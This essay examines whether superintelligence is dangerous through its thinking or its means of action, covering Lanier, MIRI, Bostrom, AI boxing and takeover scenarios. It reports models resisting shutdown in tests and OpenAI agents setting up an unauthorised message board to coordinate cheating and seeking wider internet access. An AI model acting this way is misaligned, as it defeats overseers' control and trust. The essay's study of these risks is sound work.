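# Does the danger of a superintelligence lie in what it can think or in what it can do? The dispute, and the AI-Box Experiment as evidence

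## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Some researchers fear that such a system could take control away from people or kill them. Many who hear this for the first time ask how it could, since a program is a set of signals inside a computer, has no hands, and stops if somebody switches the computer off. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that a program that can reach users or the internet could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as some crime bosses ran their empires from prison.

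Writers on AI disagree about what that answer leaves open. On one view, an artificial mind is dangerous only through the machines, infrastructure and people it can act through, so humans are safe as long as they keep control of those. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier took a narrow form of this view in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), where he placed the whole problem in the device that does the damage, which he called "the interface to physicality". Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, holds a broader form, which he calls "physicalism" in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023).

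The opposite view is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find or make its own means of action, so keeping a superintelligence away from the world gives no lasting protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold this view, as does their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's reply to Lanier, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), compares his argument to the claim that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence.

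A middle position holds that danger requires both thought and means, and that a surplus of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. A reader commenting on the essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that people need planning as well as physical and social control to pursue anything complicated together, and that power ends up with whoever is best placed to direct the others.

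Both sides agree that a mind with no means of action could not hurt anyone, and that good planning helps. They disagree about how hard it is to get from thinking to acting. Lee expects that step to require manpower, infrastructure and natural resources that a rogue system would not have at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever enough system to be able to take it with an internet connection and a few helpers.

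### The terms

The word "intelligence" causes much of the confusion, because people use it to mean both thinking well and getting one's way. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses it in the first sense, defining it as roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". His definition does not mention anything needed to carry out a plan, such as hands, money or followers.

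| Term | Meaning | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking | None is known; a chess engine does this in a single game |
| Cognition | What a system does internally: modelling, predicting, planning, inventing, choosing words | A driver working out a route before setting off |
| Actuator | A device that turns a signal into a physical effect | The motor that lifts a garage door |
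| Means of action | Everything through which a system can change the world: actuators, accounts, money, software, and people who do what it asks | A shopkeeper's van, bank account and staff |
| Capability | What a system can do when given a task and the tools for it | A surgeon can take out an appendix, given an operating theatre |
| Power | The ability to change one's surroundings to suit one's goals, which depends on position and resources as well as capability | The hospital director can close the theatre |
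| Channel | Any path by which information or influence passes between a confined system and the outside | A prisoner's letters, phone calls and visits |

Four familiar cases show how widely cognition, capability and power can differ. Lee notes that the best chess engines have a rating of about 3,500, compared with about 2,800 for the strongest humans. An engine therefore has cognition beyond any person's in its one field, and enormous capability there. But it has almost no power, because it only displays a move and a person decides whether to play it.

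A thermostat is the reverse. It only compares two numbers, yet it turns on a boiler without human approval. If an engineer connected the same device to a floodgate, a faulty reading could flood a village, even though the device would be no more intelligent. Cases like this make Lanier's position attractive.

A head of state who cannot leave bed has a body that is nearly useless as an actuator, but can still move an army with a phone call. If that person loses an election, their mind and its capability stay the same, but the army no longer obeys. The power came from the office and from other people's readiness to obey. An artificial system would also need people to obey it, and the two sides disagree about how easily it could gain that obedience.

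A bank's trading program has no motor or valve either, but it can do great damage with an account and access to a market. MIRI cites the automated trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. The loss served no goal of the program's, so it is an example of harm without power in the sense defined above. It also shows that "actuator" is too narrow a word for what a system can act through. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of robots, write that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands". That holds for a program with no connection to any machine, but a program that can reach the controls of a pump or a power station over a network can act on the physical world without human help.

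### Why a system would act against people at all

Writers who worry about superintelligence do not expect it to hate anyone. Their argument has two parts, both named by Bostrom. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. A superintelligence might care about human welfare, or it might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom thinks a goal like the second would be easier to build in than human values.

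The second part is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, called convergent instrumental goals, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources.

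The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and he explains it with a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the same robot has a use for more computing power, and for money to buy chess books and hire tutors. MIRI gives a more extreme example, a system that calculates digits of pi. The best way for it to get more digits is to turn all available resources into computers and remove anyone who might interfere.

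A modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the system keeps checking if doing so uses up nothing it values and it has nothing better to do.

Bostrom's argument has conditions that popular versions tend to omit. The agent must have a goal that extends into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent that faces equally powerful rivals, or lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently, may not benefit from expanding. His argument that a superintelligence would acquire resources without limit applies to one with mature technology and no serious rivals. It therefore describes what such a system would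 do with great power, but doesn't explain how it got that power.

Critics have found a gap in the inference itself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs a system that gives such things very little weight, and Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish that such a system is likely. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related result by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who studied agents whose desires are picked at random.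 He found that they are biased towards keeping their desires and keeping their options open, but not guaranteed to do either, and that the odds of such an agent acting to promote its own survival are no better than even.

Experiments on current models weakly support the thesis. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation. In one, Lynch and colleagues put 16 major models in crises where they faced shutdown, and some resisted. But the scenarios left harmful action as the only way to protect the model's goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

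An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is harder to explain in that way, because nobody designed it to bring out such behaviour. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, studied more than 1,200 of the company's agents on test tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve honestly. The agents set up a message board without permission and used it to coordinate their cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they also worked to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group in general. That is resource acquisition much as Bostrom described it, although the agents' aim was only to pass a test.

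Whether a system would turn on people and whether it could succeed are separate questions, and some writers answer them in opposite ways. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), does not doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but he questions whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had wants. Lee, reviewing the same book in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, accepts that designers cannot make AI models reliably follow human values, but doubts that a superhuman system would become powerful enough to kill everyone. The dispute over thinking and doing assumes a hostile or indifferent superintelligence and concerns only what it could do.

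### What a box is

If the danger lies in what a system can reach, an obvious remedy is to let it reach very little. A box, also called confinement or containment, cuts a system off from the world except for chosen channels. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, describe the usual form, in which a powerful AI has only limited communication with a human liaison. This person, the gatekeeper, can decide to release the system.

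A box can limit an AI in several ways. It can isolate the system physically, with no network cable, no radio and no control over machinery. It can restrict information, for instance by allowing only a yes or no in reply to each question. It can also restrict who may question the system and read its answers. A box can be strict in one of these ways and lax in another. A computer in a sealed room with no network link is well isolated physically, but if it prints long letters that the whole staff can read, it can communicate at length with many possible helpers. A public service that answers only yes or no reveals little in each reply, but it may reply to millions of people. Letting a single trusted gatekeeper chat freely with the system restricts who has access but hardly restricts the information. The AI-Box Experiment, a text-chat game in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another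 into releasing it, imitates that last arrangement.

Bloom and Multicore also list measures that work on the system itself, such as wiping its memory periodically or running it inside a simulated world where bad intentions would show first. They do not expect any box to hold a superintelligence in the long term, and note that merely showing people text the system has written carries some risk.

### What hangs on the answer

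The two views lead to different precautions. Lee would protect power plants and factories from hacking, and would be slow to give software control of cars, humanoid robots and military drones. He also cites advice from Matthew Mittelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, to run safety-critical systems on separate networks controlled by workers on site. Lee thinks it is easier to limit the harm a rogue system can do than to prevent every such system from existing, just as societies function despite having some criminals. Those who think a superintelligence could use its intelligence to gain the means to act expect it to find any weakness these protections miss. For them, the important decisions are whether to build it at all and, if so, what goals to give it.

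Up to a point, a government could do both. Terrorists and foreign states also attack power grids, and Lee recommends his precautions whether or not a rogue AI ever does. But the two sides disagree about how much time people would have to respond. Lee expects any takeover to be gradual and last decades, because robots would first have to learn the physical work that keeps data centres running, and he thinks people could change course during that time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people would not have that time, and safeguards added after the system was running would come too late.

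## Is the danger in the actuator rather than in the mind?

Lanier's claim that the problem is in the device comes near the end of an essay he wrote in November 2014 for Edge, a website where scientists and writers answer one another's essays. Most of the essay attacks the idea of AI as a new kind of creature, which Lanier compares to a religion. He then turns to the fear that AI will take over the planet and answers it with a story about drones.

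Somebody finds a way to 3-D print a small, cheap drone that can fly around and kill people. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print a great many and send them out to kill at random. In the other, a self-directed program takes over 3-D printers and does the same. Lanier asks whether it makes any difference which of these happens. His argument has five steps:

1. Drones sent by teenagers or terrorists would kill people, and would be hard to stop once there were enough of them.
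2. Drones sent by a self-directed program would kill people in just the same way.
3. If there were enough drones, even a random process could do it.
4. The drone is there every time, while the sender can change without changing the harm.
5. So "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", and the AI matters little.

He concludes that society has to find a way to stop people doing harm with such devices, and he expects this to need a new social structure "that isn't perfect anarchy". He calls going after the algorithm instead "totally misdirected", because the drones would still be there if nobody ever built an AI. He suspects that people in technology talk about rogue AI to avoid this political problem. He also remarks that no algorithm was good enough to run the drones in 2014, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

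This has considerable merit as policy. A society that kept killer drones scarce would be safer from anyone or anything that might send them, and it wouldn't first have to settle whether superintelligence is coming.

### What the drone story holds fixed

The problem is in step 2, where Lanier stipulates that the program is "doing exactly the same thing" as the teenagers. He changes what kind of mind sends the drones but not how clever it is. Two senders with the same drones and the same ability to use them will do the same harm, but we can't infer from this case how much harm a sender who is much better at using them would do.

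Step 3 depends on the condition "if there's enough of them". Aim hardly matters with a million drones, but if there were only ten, a random process would mostly miss people, while a good planner could pick the ten people whose loss would most harm a country. Lanier's claim that the sender is unimportant is therefore true only where the means are already plentiful.

The program also has to get control of the printers. Teenagers can buy a printer, but the program "takes over" other people's, and Lanier doesn't explain how. That is the disputed step from thinking to acting. The second scenario requires that the program be able to break into the printers, and if it does so by being clever, then its intelligence gave it its actuators.

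Lanier's thought experiment assumes that the drone already exists, but somebody had to invent it. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a mind finds or builds a weapon nobody had thought of. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker, another sceptic in the Edge discussion, defined intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal". On that definition, intelligence changes the means available, which Lanier holds constant.

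Lanier's essay contains a counterexample to his own claim. Before he discusses drones, he complains at length about recommendation engines, the programs that suggest what to buy, watch or read and whom to date. He thinks people tend to accept what a program tells them about themselves, and that nobody can tell where these systems stop measuring people's tastes and start manipulating them. He expects this to lead to "mass incompetence", not a takeover. But a program that shifts what millions of people choose is acting on the world through a screen, and a law about dangerous devices would not cover it. His worries seem to have since moved further toward this kind of influence. His website lists a 2023 *Guardian* headline in which the danger is that something "drives us insane", though a headline is weak evidence of what he thinks.

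### The replies

MIRI replied four days after the essay appeared, in an aside in a footnote. It argued only that, on Lanier's reasoning, humans would rule the planet because of their actuators. The comparison is meant to show that his reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. Humans did everything they have done to other species with their hands and the tools they held, so by Lanier's method the hands would be "the part that causes the problem", yet hardly anyone would explain human dominance that way.

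Brains alone may not explain human power either. Humans also had hands, large numbers, and tools and knowledge that each generation inherited from the last. People today have much the same brains and hands as people 20,000 years ago, and without that inheritance they could do only a tiny fraction of what they do now. MIRI's comparison is good evidence that actuators alone don't explain power, but it doesn't show that a single new mind, with no tools or followers, would repeat what a whole species did over thousands of years.

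The remark also changes the subject slightly, since Lanier was talking about harming people and MIRI was talking about ruling them. A random process with enough drones could kill a lot of people but could not govern anyone, so intelligence may matter much more for taking over than for killing on a large scale.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, joined the Edge discussion later that month. He is worried about machines that make very good decisions, where "good" means only that the decisions achieve the objective somebody gave them. Russell points out that when a program controls several quantities and its objective mentions only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, because doing so helps a little with the objective and the objective doesn't penalize it. A program told to keep a greenhouse as warm as possible, and given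 control of a village's gas supply, might burn all the gas, because its objective doesn't include the villagers' heating.

The greenhouse program can only waste the gas if it controls the valve. If it had the same bad objective but could only open and shut a window, it would do little damage. Lanier could agree with this. Russell, however, shares Bostrom's view that a sufficiently capable system would acquire resources, so it would not stay limited to the equipment it was first given. He is particularly concerned about a system connected through the internet to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure, because the damage it did might be irreversible.

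Russell's reply includes a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, crossing a road in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell tells the story as a warning to people who declare things impossible. It is also a clear case of a thought opening up a new means of action, though Russell did not spell this out. Nobody listing dangerous devices in 1933 would have included a uranium bomb. But the thought did nothing by itself, and Szilard needed a laboratory and other people's discoveries before he could demonstrate neutron-induced fission in uranium in March 1939.

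Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, disagreed with Lanier, who thinks remedies aimed at the algorithm are misdirected. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, on his blog The Technium, Kelly treats bad decisions by AI as an engineering problem, and says people will change a program if they dislike its decisions. He finds it hard to imagine a program locking its makers out. He argues that engineers would have no use for software they couldn't alter, and that an AI might just as well decide to let anyone modify it.

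MIRI answers with Bostrom's point about keeping one's final goals unchanged, which implies that the program would resist the change unless it trusted whoever was making it. Kelly's remedy also requires that people survive the mistake and can still reach the program afterwards. That is plausible for his own examples of AI reading X-rays, driving cars and aiming missiles. In each of them, people would have handed over the decision and connected the machine themselves, so the system could kill somebody without any escape or takeover. This supports Lanier's case for watching what we connect software to.

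### Why "which matters more?" may have no answer

Lanier and MIRI both write as though either the mind or the actuator must be the important part. If harm depends on the two multiplied together, "Which one is important?" may be a bad question.

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with heredity and upbringing. Tredoux (2019), in *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*, traces the standard illustration to a 1958 textbook by Donald Hebb. Hebb was objecting to the statement that 80 per cent of intelligence comes from heredity and 20 per cent from environment. Taken literally, it would mean that a man who never had the chance to learn a language would keep 80 per cent of his ability to solve problems. Hebb compared this to asking how much the width of a field contributes to its area. A field 30 metres wide and 40 metres long covers 1,200 square metres, but no portion of that belongs to the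 width, because the area falls to zero if either side does.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, makes the point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, nobody can assign each of them a share of a single event. The same is true of a drone attack, because the mind and the drone interact to cause it.

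Tredoux thinks people have misused the rectangle analogy, and he is partly right. A single rectangle's area can't be divided into a share due to length and a share due to width, but the differences in area among many rectangles can. If the rectangles all have the same width, length accounts for every difference. A textbook figure from Macmillan, *A geometric analogy to heritability*, shows one group like that and another in which width accounts for every difference. Likewise, skill explains any difference in harm among attackers who all have ten drones, while the number of drones explains it among equally skilled attackers.

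The answer depends on which cases one compares. Lanier compares senders of equal ability and then imagines a world without the drones, which makes the drones look decisive. MIRI's remark suggests comparing humans with other animals, many of which are stronger and faster than we are, so the mind looks decisive. Lewontin warned about this problem. He drew two genotypes with the same average performance across a range of temperatures, one doing better in the cold and the other in the heat. Someone who collected data only in cold places would conclude that the first was simply superior.

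Tredoux also claims that even in a single rectangle, one side can contribute more to the area than the other. In a 3 by 4 rectangle, he argues, the side of 4 contributes more because 4 is larger than 3, and he uses logarithms to turn the multiplication into an addition so that the two contributions can be compared. This works, if at all, only because both sides are lengths. Skill and means have no common unit, so there is no fact about which is larger.

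Logarithms can still divide up a change. If skill doubles while means grow eightfold, harm grows sixteenfold, which is four doublings. One comes from skill and three from means, whatever the units. Philosophers still dispute whether such a division identifies causes. Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of such methods. Jonathan Egeland defends heritability estimates as evidence about causes, arguing in part that they meet a test of manipulability, which roughly means that one could alter the effect by altering the cause. That test is more useful than any percentage for choosing safeguards, because people need to know how much harm would fall if they reduced the means, and how much it would fall if the mind were weaker.

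### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how the answer depends on one assumption. The example assumes that harm equals skill times means, where means is the number of usable devices, accounts and helpers, and skill is the harm a system can do with one of them. It compares a system of skill 2 with a system of skill 10, each starting with 10 units of means.

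Suppose first that the means stay fixed. The weaker system does 2 × 10 = 20 units of harm in each period and the stronger does 10 × 10 = 100, so the stronger one is always five times as dangerous. Anyone who takes away nine-tenths of the means cuts the harm by nine-tenths in both cases, to 2 and to 10, without having to understand either mind. Lanier's policy works in this case, which is the one his thought experiment describes.

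Now suppose each system uses its means to get more, and its means grow by 10 per cent per period for each point of skill. The weaker system's means then grow by 20 per cent each period, while the stronger system's means double.

| Period | Means at skill 2 | Harm at skill 2 | Means at skill 10 | Harm at skill 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| After 5 | 25 | 50 | 320 | 3,200 |
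| After 10 | 62 | 124 | 10,240 | 102,400 |

The stronger system starts out five times as dangerous as the weaker one, and after ten periods it is more than 800 times as dangerous. Taking away nine-tenths of each system's means at the outset would delay the stronger one by only a little over three periods and the weaker one by almost thirteen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a world like this, in which keeping devices out of a system's reach delays it, but the delay is shorter the cleverer the system is.

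In the stronger system's column, harm doubles ten times, each time because the system's means doubled. Dividing that growth between means and skill would attribute all of it to means, even though skill determined how fast the means grew. When one cause works through another, this kind of calculation can attribute the effect to the wrong one. Lewontin gives a similar example, in which a gene affects skin colour and employers discriminate by skin colour, so economic success counts as heritable under the standard equation.

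The result therefore depends on how strongly skill speeds up the growth of means. Suppose factories, shipping and construction limit the growth of any system's means to 20 per cent per period, however clever the system is. The stronger system then ends with 62 units of means and does about 620 units of harm, five times as much as the weaker one, which is the same ratio as at the start. This is close to what Lee expects when he says a takeover would last decades. The drone story can't help us choose between these growth rates because nothing in it grows. The remark about human actuators can't help either.

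In this model, a system that starts with no means never acquires any, because there is nothing to grow from, so a perfect box would work. But a confined system that can talk to a gatekeeper has some means, though they may be small, because it might persuade the gatekeeper.

The formula also overstates how much a surplus of one factor can make up for a shortage of the other. It treats skill 100 with one drone as equal to skill 10 with ten drones, but one drone can only be in one place, however well somebody flies it.

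It also wrongly treats skill and means as separate. An artificial mind runs on computers that need electricity and repair, and those are means too. It may also depend on people's continuing work. Lanier describes how the translation services of 2014 had to collect fresh examples from millions of human translators every day to keep up with news and slang. If a system's skill depends on its hardware, more means bring more skill, which brings more means, so the table understates the growth.

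The same dependence gives people a way to limit the harm. Suppose skill is proportional to computing power. Halving the stronger system's other means at the start would halve the harm after ten periods, to 51,200. Halving its computers instead would reduce its skill to 5 and its growth to 50 per cent per period, and the harm would be about 2,900. When means can grow, computers are a much better target for control than drones, and they are just as physical. Lanier's advice to regulate devices might be sound after all, if the devices included the computers the system runs on. But proportionality is a guess, and this control would weaken if the system learned to get the same skill from fewer computers.

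## Does greater intelligence bring power?

In the worked example, the more intelligent system became overwhelmingly powerful only when its skill also made its resources grow faster. Writers who expect this to happen in reality usually start with the only known case, that of humans, who are physically weak but became the most powerful animal on Earth.

### The comparison with other animals

In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines how early humans might have looked to an observer millions of years ago. The ancestors of lions had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. Humans had soft fingers, too weak to break a tree. They would have needed steel to cut stone, but none was lying about, and no human body gets hot enough to melt metal. The observer would have ruled out swords, let alone aircraft or nuclear weapons, but humans made all of these because they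 could work out the intermediate steps, such as a fire, then a furnace, then a blade.

On this account, science is thought turned into tools. Yudkowsky uses this account to answer people who ask how an AI without a robot body could do anything over the internet, or where it would get money. He points out that the first humans had no money and that people later invented it. He also counts charisma and creativity as the brain's work, so by "intelligence" he means far more than being good at exams.

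Written out in full, the inference from animals to AI goes like this:

1. Humans control their surroundings far more than any other animal does.
2. They don't owe this to strength, teeth or armour. The main difference is in what their brains can do.
3. So better thinking, given time, produces the tools that bring power.
4. A superintelligence would think much better than humans.
5. So it would gain power over humans, as humans did over other animals.

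Yudkowsky's essay compares humans with lions and wolves, but the more familiar comparison is with chimpanzees. In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman disputes steps 2 and 3 of the chimpanzee version. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture evolved and not because people became innately cleverer.

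Chapman overstates his case about early humans. Long before farming, humans had fire and spears and had settled Australia, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But he is right that most of the growth in power came late, while human brains stayed much the same, and this is a problem for step 3. Brainpower may still be necessary, since chimpanzees could not use human knowledge to build railways.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more careful version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He writes that cognitive abilities give humans the power to transform the world "collectively", and only together with the culture and technology they inherit and create. His examples are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and a giant open-pit mine, which no one person could have built. With those qualifications, steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny, but step 5 no longer follows directly from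 them. They support the claim that a population of better thinkers with many tools would become powerful.

A single system facing an equipped civilisation would be in a different position from early humans. In some ways its position would be better, because laboratories, factories and banks already exist, and it could read much of what humans have written down. But people, unlike the lions that early humans faced, could recognise that they were in a contest, study their rival's weapons and build their own. They would also have other AI systems to help them, and could switch their rival off. The history of our species is good evidence that thinking can lead to enormous power, but we can't use it to estimate how fast this would happen against an opponent who also thinks.

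### One clever mind among many

Among humans, the link between intelligence and power looks much weaker. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence could instead mean skill with abstract ideas, but he notes, "The physicists are not running the world", and suspects that this skill predicts extreme power even less well than height does. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together.

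A weak correlation between intelligence and power among people is weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Height is a poor guide to who is the best player on a professional basketball team, because nearly everyone on it is tall, but a team of ten-year-olds would lose every game against professionals. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a gap like the one between the children and the professionals.

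Patel's point that intelligence brings more power to groups than to individuals is harder to answer. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. The national figures are weaker evidence than they sound, since wealth also buys the schooling and health care that raise test scores. Still, inventors like Trevithick did more for their country's power than for their own. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

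However, a reader replied to Patel that an AI could itself be a group, running as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate on the same goals. Such a group would have Trevithick's inventiveness many times over, and its members would have no difficulty trusting one another, but it would still lack physical resources like Britain's coal mines and ships.

The economist Robin Hanson had raised the problem of scale years earlier, in the blog exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that asks investors to pay for a set of tools, each of which helps improve the others. The company plans to keep its main improvements to itself until it is ready to take over the world. A sensible investor would ask why these tools should improve faster than everyone else's. The rest of the economy also consists of people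 making tools for one another, and there are far more of them. A firm that works alone has to invent whatever it doesn't buy. An AI project that tried to get ahead alone would likewise compete with everything the rest of the world was improving, including other AI systems.

Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and much else, but other companies took up the ideas, and Engelbart's laboratory did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI that redesigned its own thinking would become better at making further improvements. This difference defeats Hanson's objection only if the AI improves itself fast enough to outpace the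 whole economy before rivals copy the improvements.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has misled people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and divide intelligence into capability and power. They see AI as another technology for people to use. In their view, a more capable system gives more power to the people who control it, without necessarily gaining power itself. They therefore expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they reject the idea that advanced AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis as "a long causal chain" between greater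 capability and its effects on society, in which benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys the system.

The distinction is sound, and it explains why a chess engine can beat every human player without having power over anyone. But it leaves open whether a capable system could take power that nobody gave it, as a burglar takes goods without the owner's permission. The OpenAI agents set up their unauthorised message board during tests, so a system may start acquiring the means to power before anyone decides to deploy it.

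Adam Elkus expects other people to be the main obstacle. His essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for everything that gets in the way of a plan. Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and depended on spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. He already commanded a state and an army, yet he badly misjudged how the Ukrainians would respond. A disembodied AI would also depend on other people for information and for action. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, humans suffer from friction while the machine never does. He also points out that Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to fool the software that set their prices, and that public health agencies, despite their expertise, could not get many Americans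 to wear masks.

These cases show that intelligence and authority often fail to influence people, but a cleverer planner would probably do better in some of them. Putin's informants had an obvious reason to flatter him, and a good judge of evidence would have allowed for it. Persuading a country to wear masks also requires millions of people to agree, while getting a parcel delivered requires only one. Friction hampers the people trying to stop an AI as well. Elkus grants that his objections do not decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

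### How much of the work is thinking?

Even with willing helpers, a system trying to develop new technology would have to find out what works. MIRI's *The Problem* suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to win a conflict because they would have better technology, just as a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

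The soldiers of a modern army, however, have no better brains than the knights of 1066. They would win because of tanks and aircraft that others had already built. The comparison therefore shows how decisive superior technology is once it exists, but not how quickly a nation of fast thinkers could produce it.

Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the assumption that a superintelligence could solve hard problems almost at once. His essay *Thinkism* (2008), on The Technium, responds to a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. Kelly objects that "intelligence alone" can't solve such problems. Nobody could learn how cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the data needed don't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and cells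 take days, months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a collider to discover new particles.

Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly lists creativity and imagination among the things that intelligence must combine with, whereas Yudkowsky counts them as part of intelligence. A superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense would have them, so only Kelly's objections about data and time still apply. Those objections are strong, but they are about speed, and Kelly himself expects a super AI to accelerate science. If the acceleration is large, his conclusion that "you can relax" doesn't follow, because the danger would remain even if it took ten years to arrive.

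MIRI accepts that testing would slow its nation of scientists. A car that is 100 times faster does not make shopping 100 times faster, because the driver still has to sit in traffic and walk round the shop. But fast thinkers can change how they work. Software developers at Google try several designs a day because testing is easy for them, while engineers who build space probes plan carefully, run simulations and test far less. A mind for which every test was slow could approach all its work as the probe engineers do. MIRI also expects it to prefer very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which complete experiments sooner than large machines do.

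In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it adds when everything else stays the same. He names five limits on what a superintelligence could achieve. Processes in the outside world, such as cell division, run at their own speed. Some questions need data that nobody has. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an excellent mind predicts them only slightly better than a good one. Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and the need for consent. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. Amodei thinks intelligent systems would find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

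A simple formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows how thinking 10,000 times faster could produce a gain of only ten. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that better thinking can't shorten, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up the rest. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

If a tenth of a project's time is unavoidable waiting and the rest goes 10,000 times faster, the whole project goes just under ten times faster. If the waiting is only a hundredth, the project goes about 99 times faster. Further increases in thinking speed soon add little, because the overall speedup depends almost entirely on *w*, the share of the original time spent waiting. MIRI's space-probe argument is in effect a claim that *w* would shrink.

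The table below uses a new drug as an example of where the waiting comes from. The durations are invented but roughly realistic, and the third column assumes that thinking takes no time.

| Step | Years now | Years with instant thinking | Why time remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a compound | 4 | 0.5 | Chemists still have to make the compound and test it on cells |
| Test it on animals | 1 | 0.75 | Harm takes time to appear |
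| Check safety and dose in people | 1.5 | 1 | Doctors raise the dose gradually and watch |
| Test in patients whether it works | 3.5 | 2.5 | Recovery, relapse or death takes as long as it takes |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 0.25 | Officials have to decide |
| Total | 11 | 5 | |

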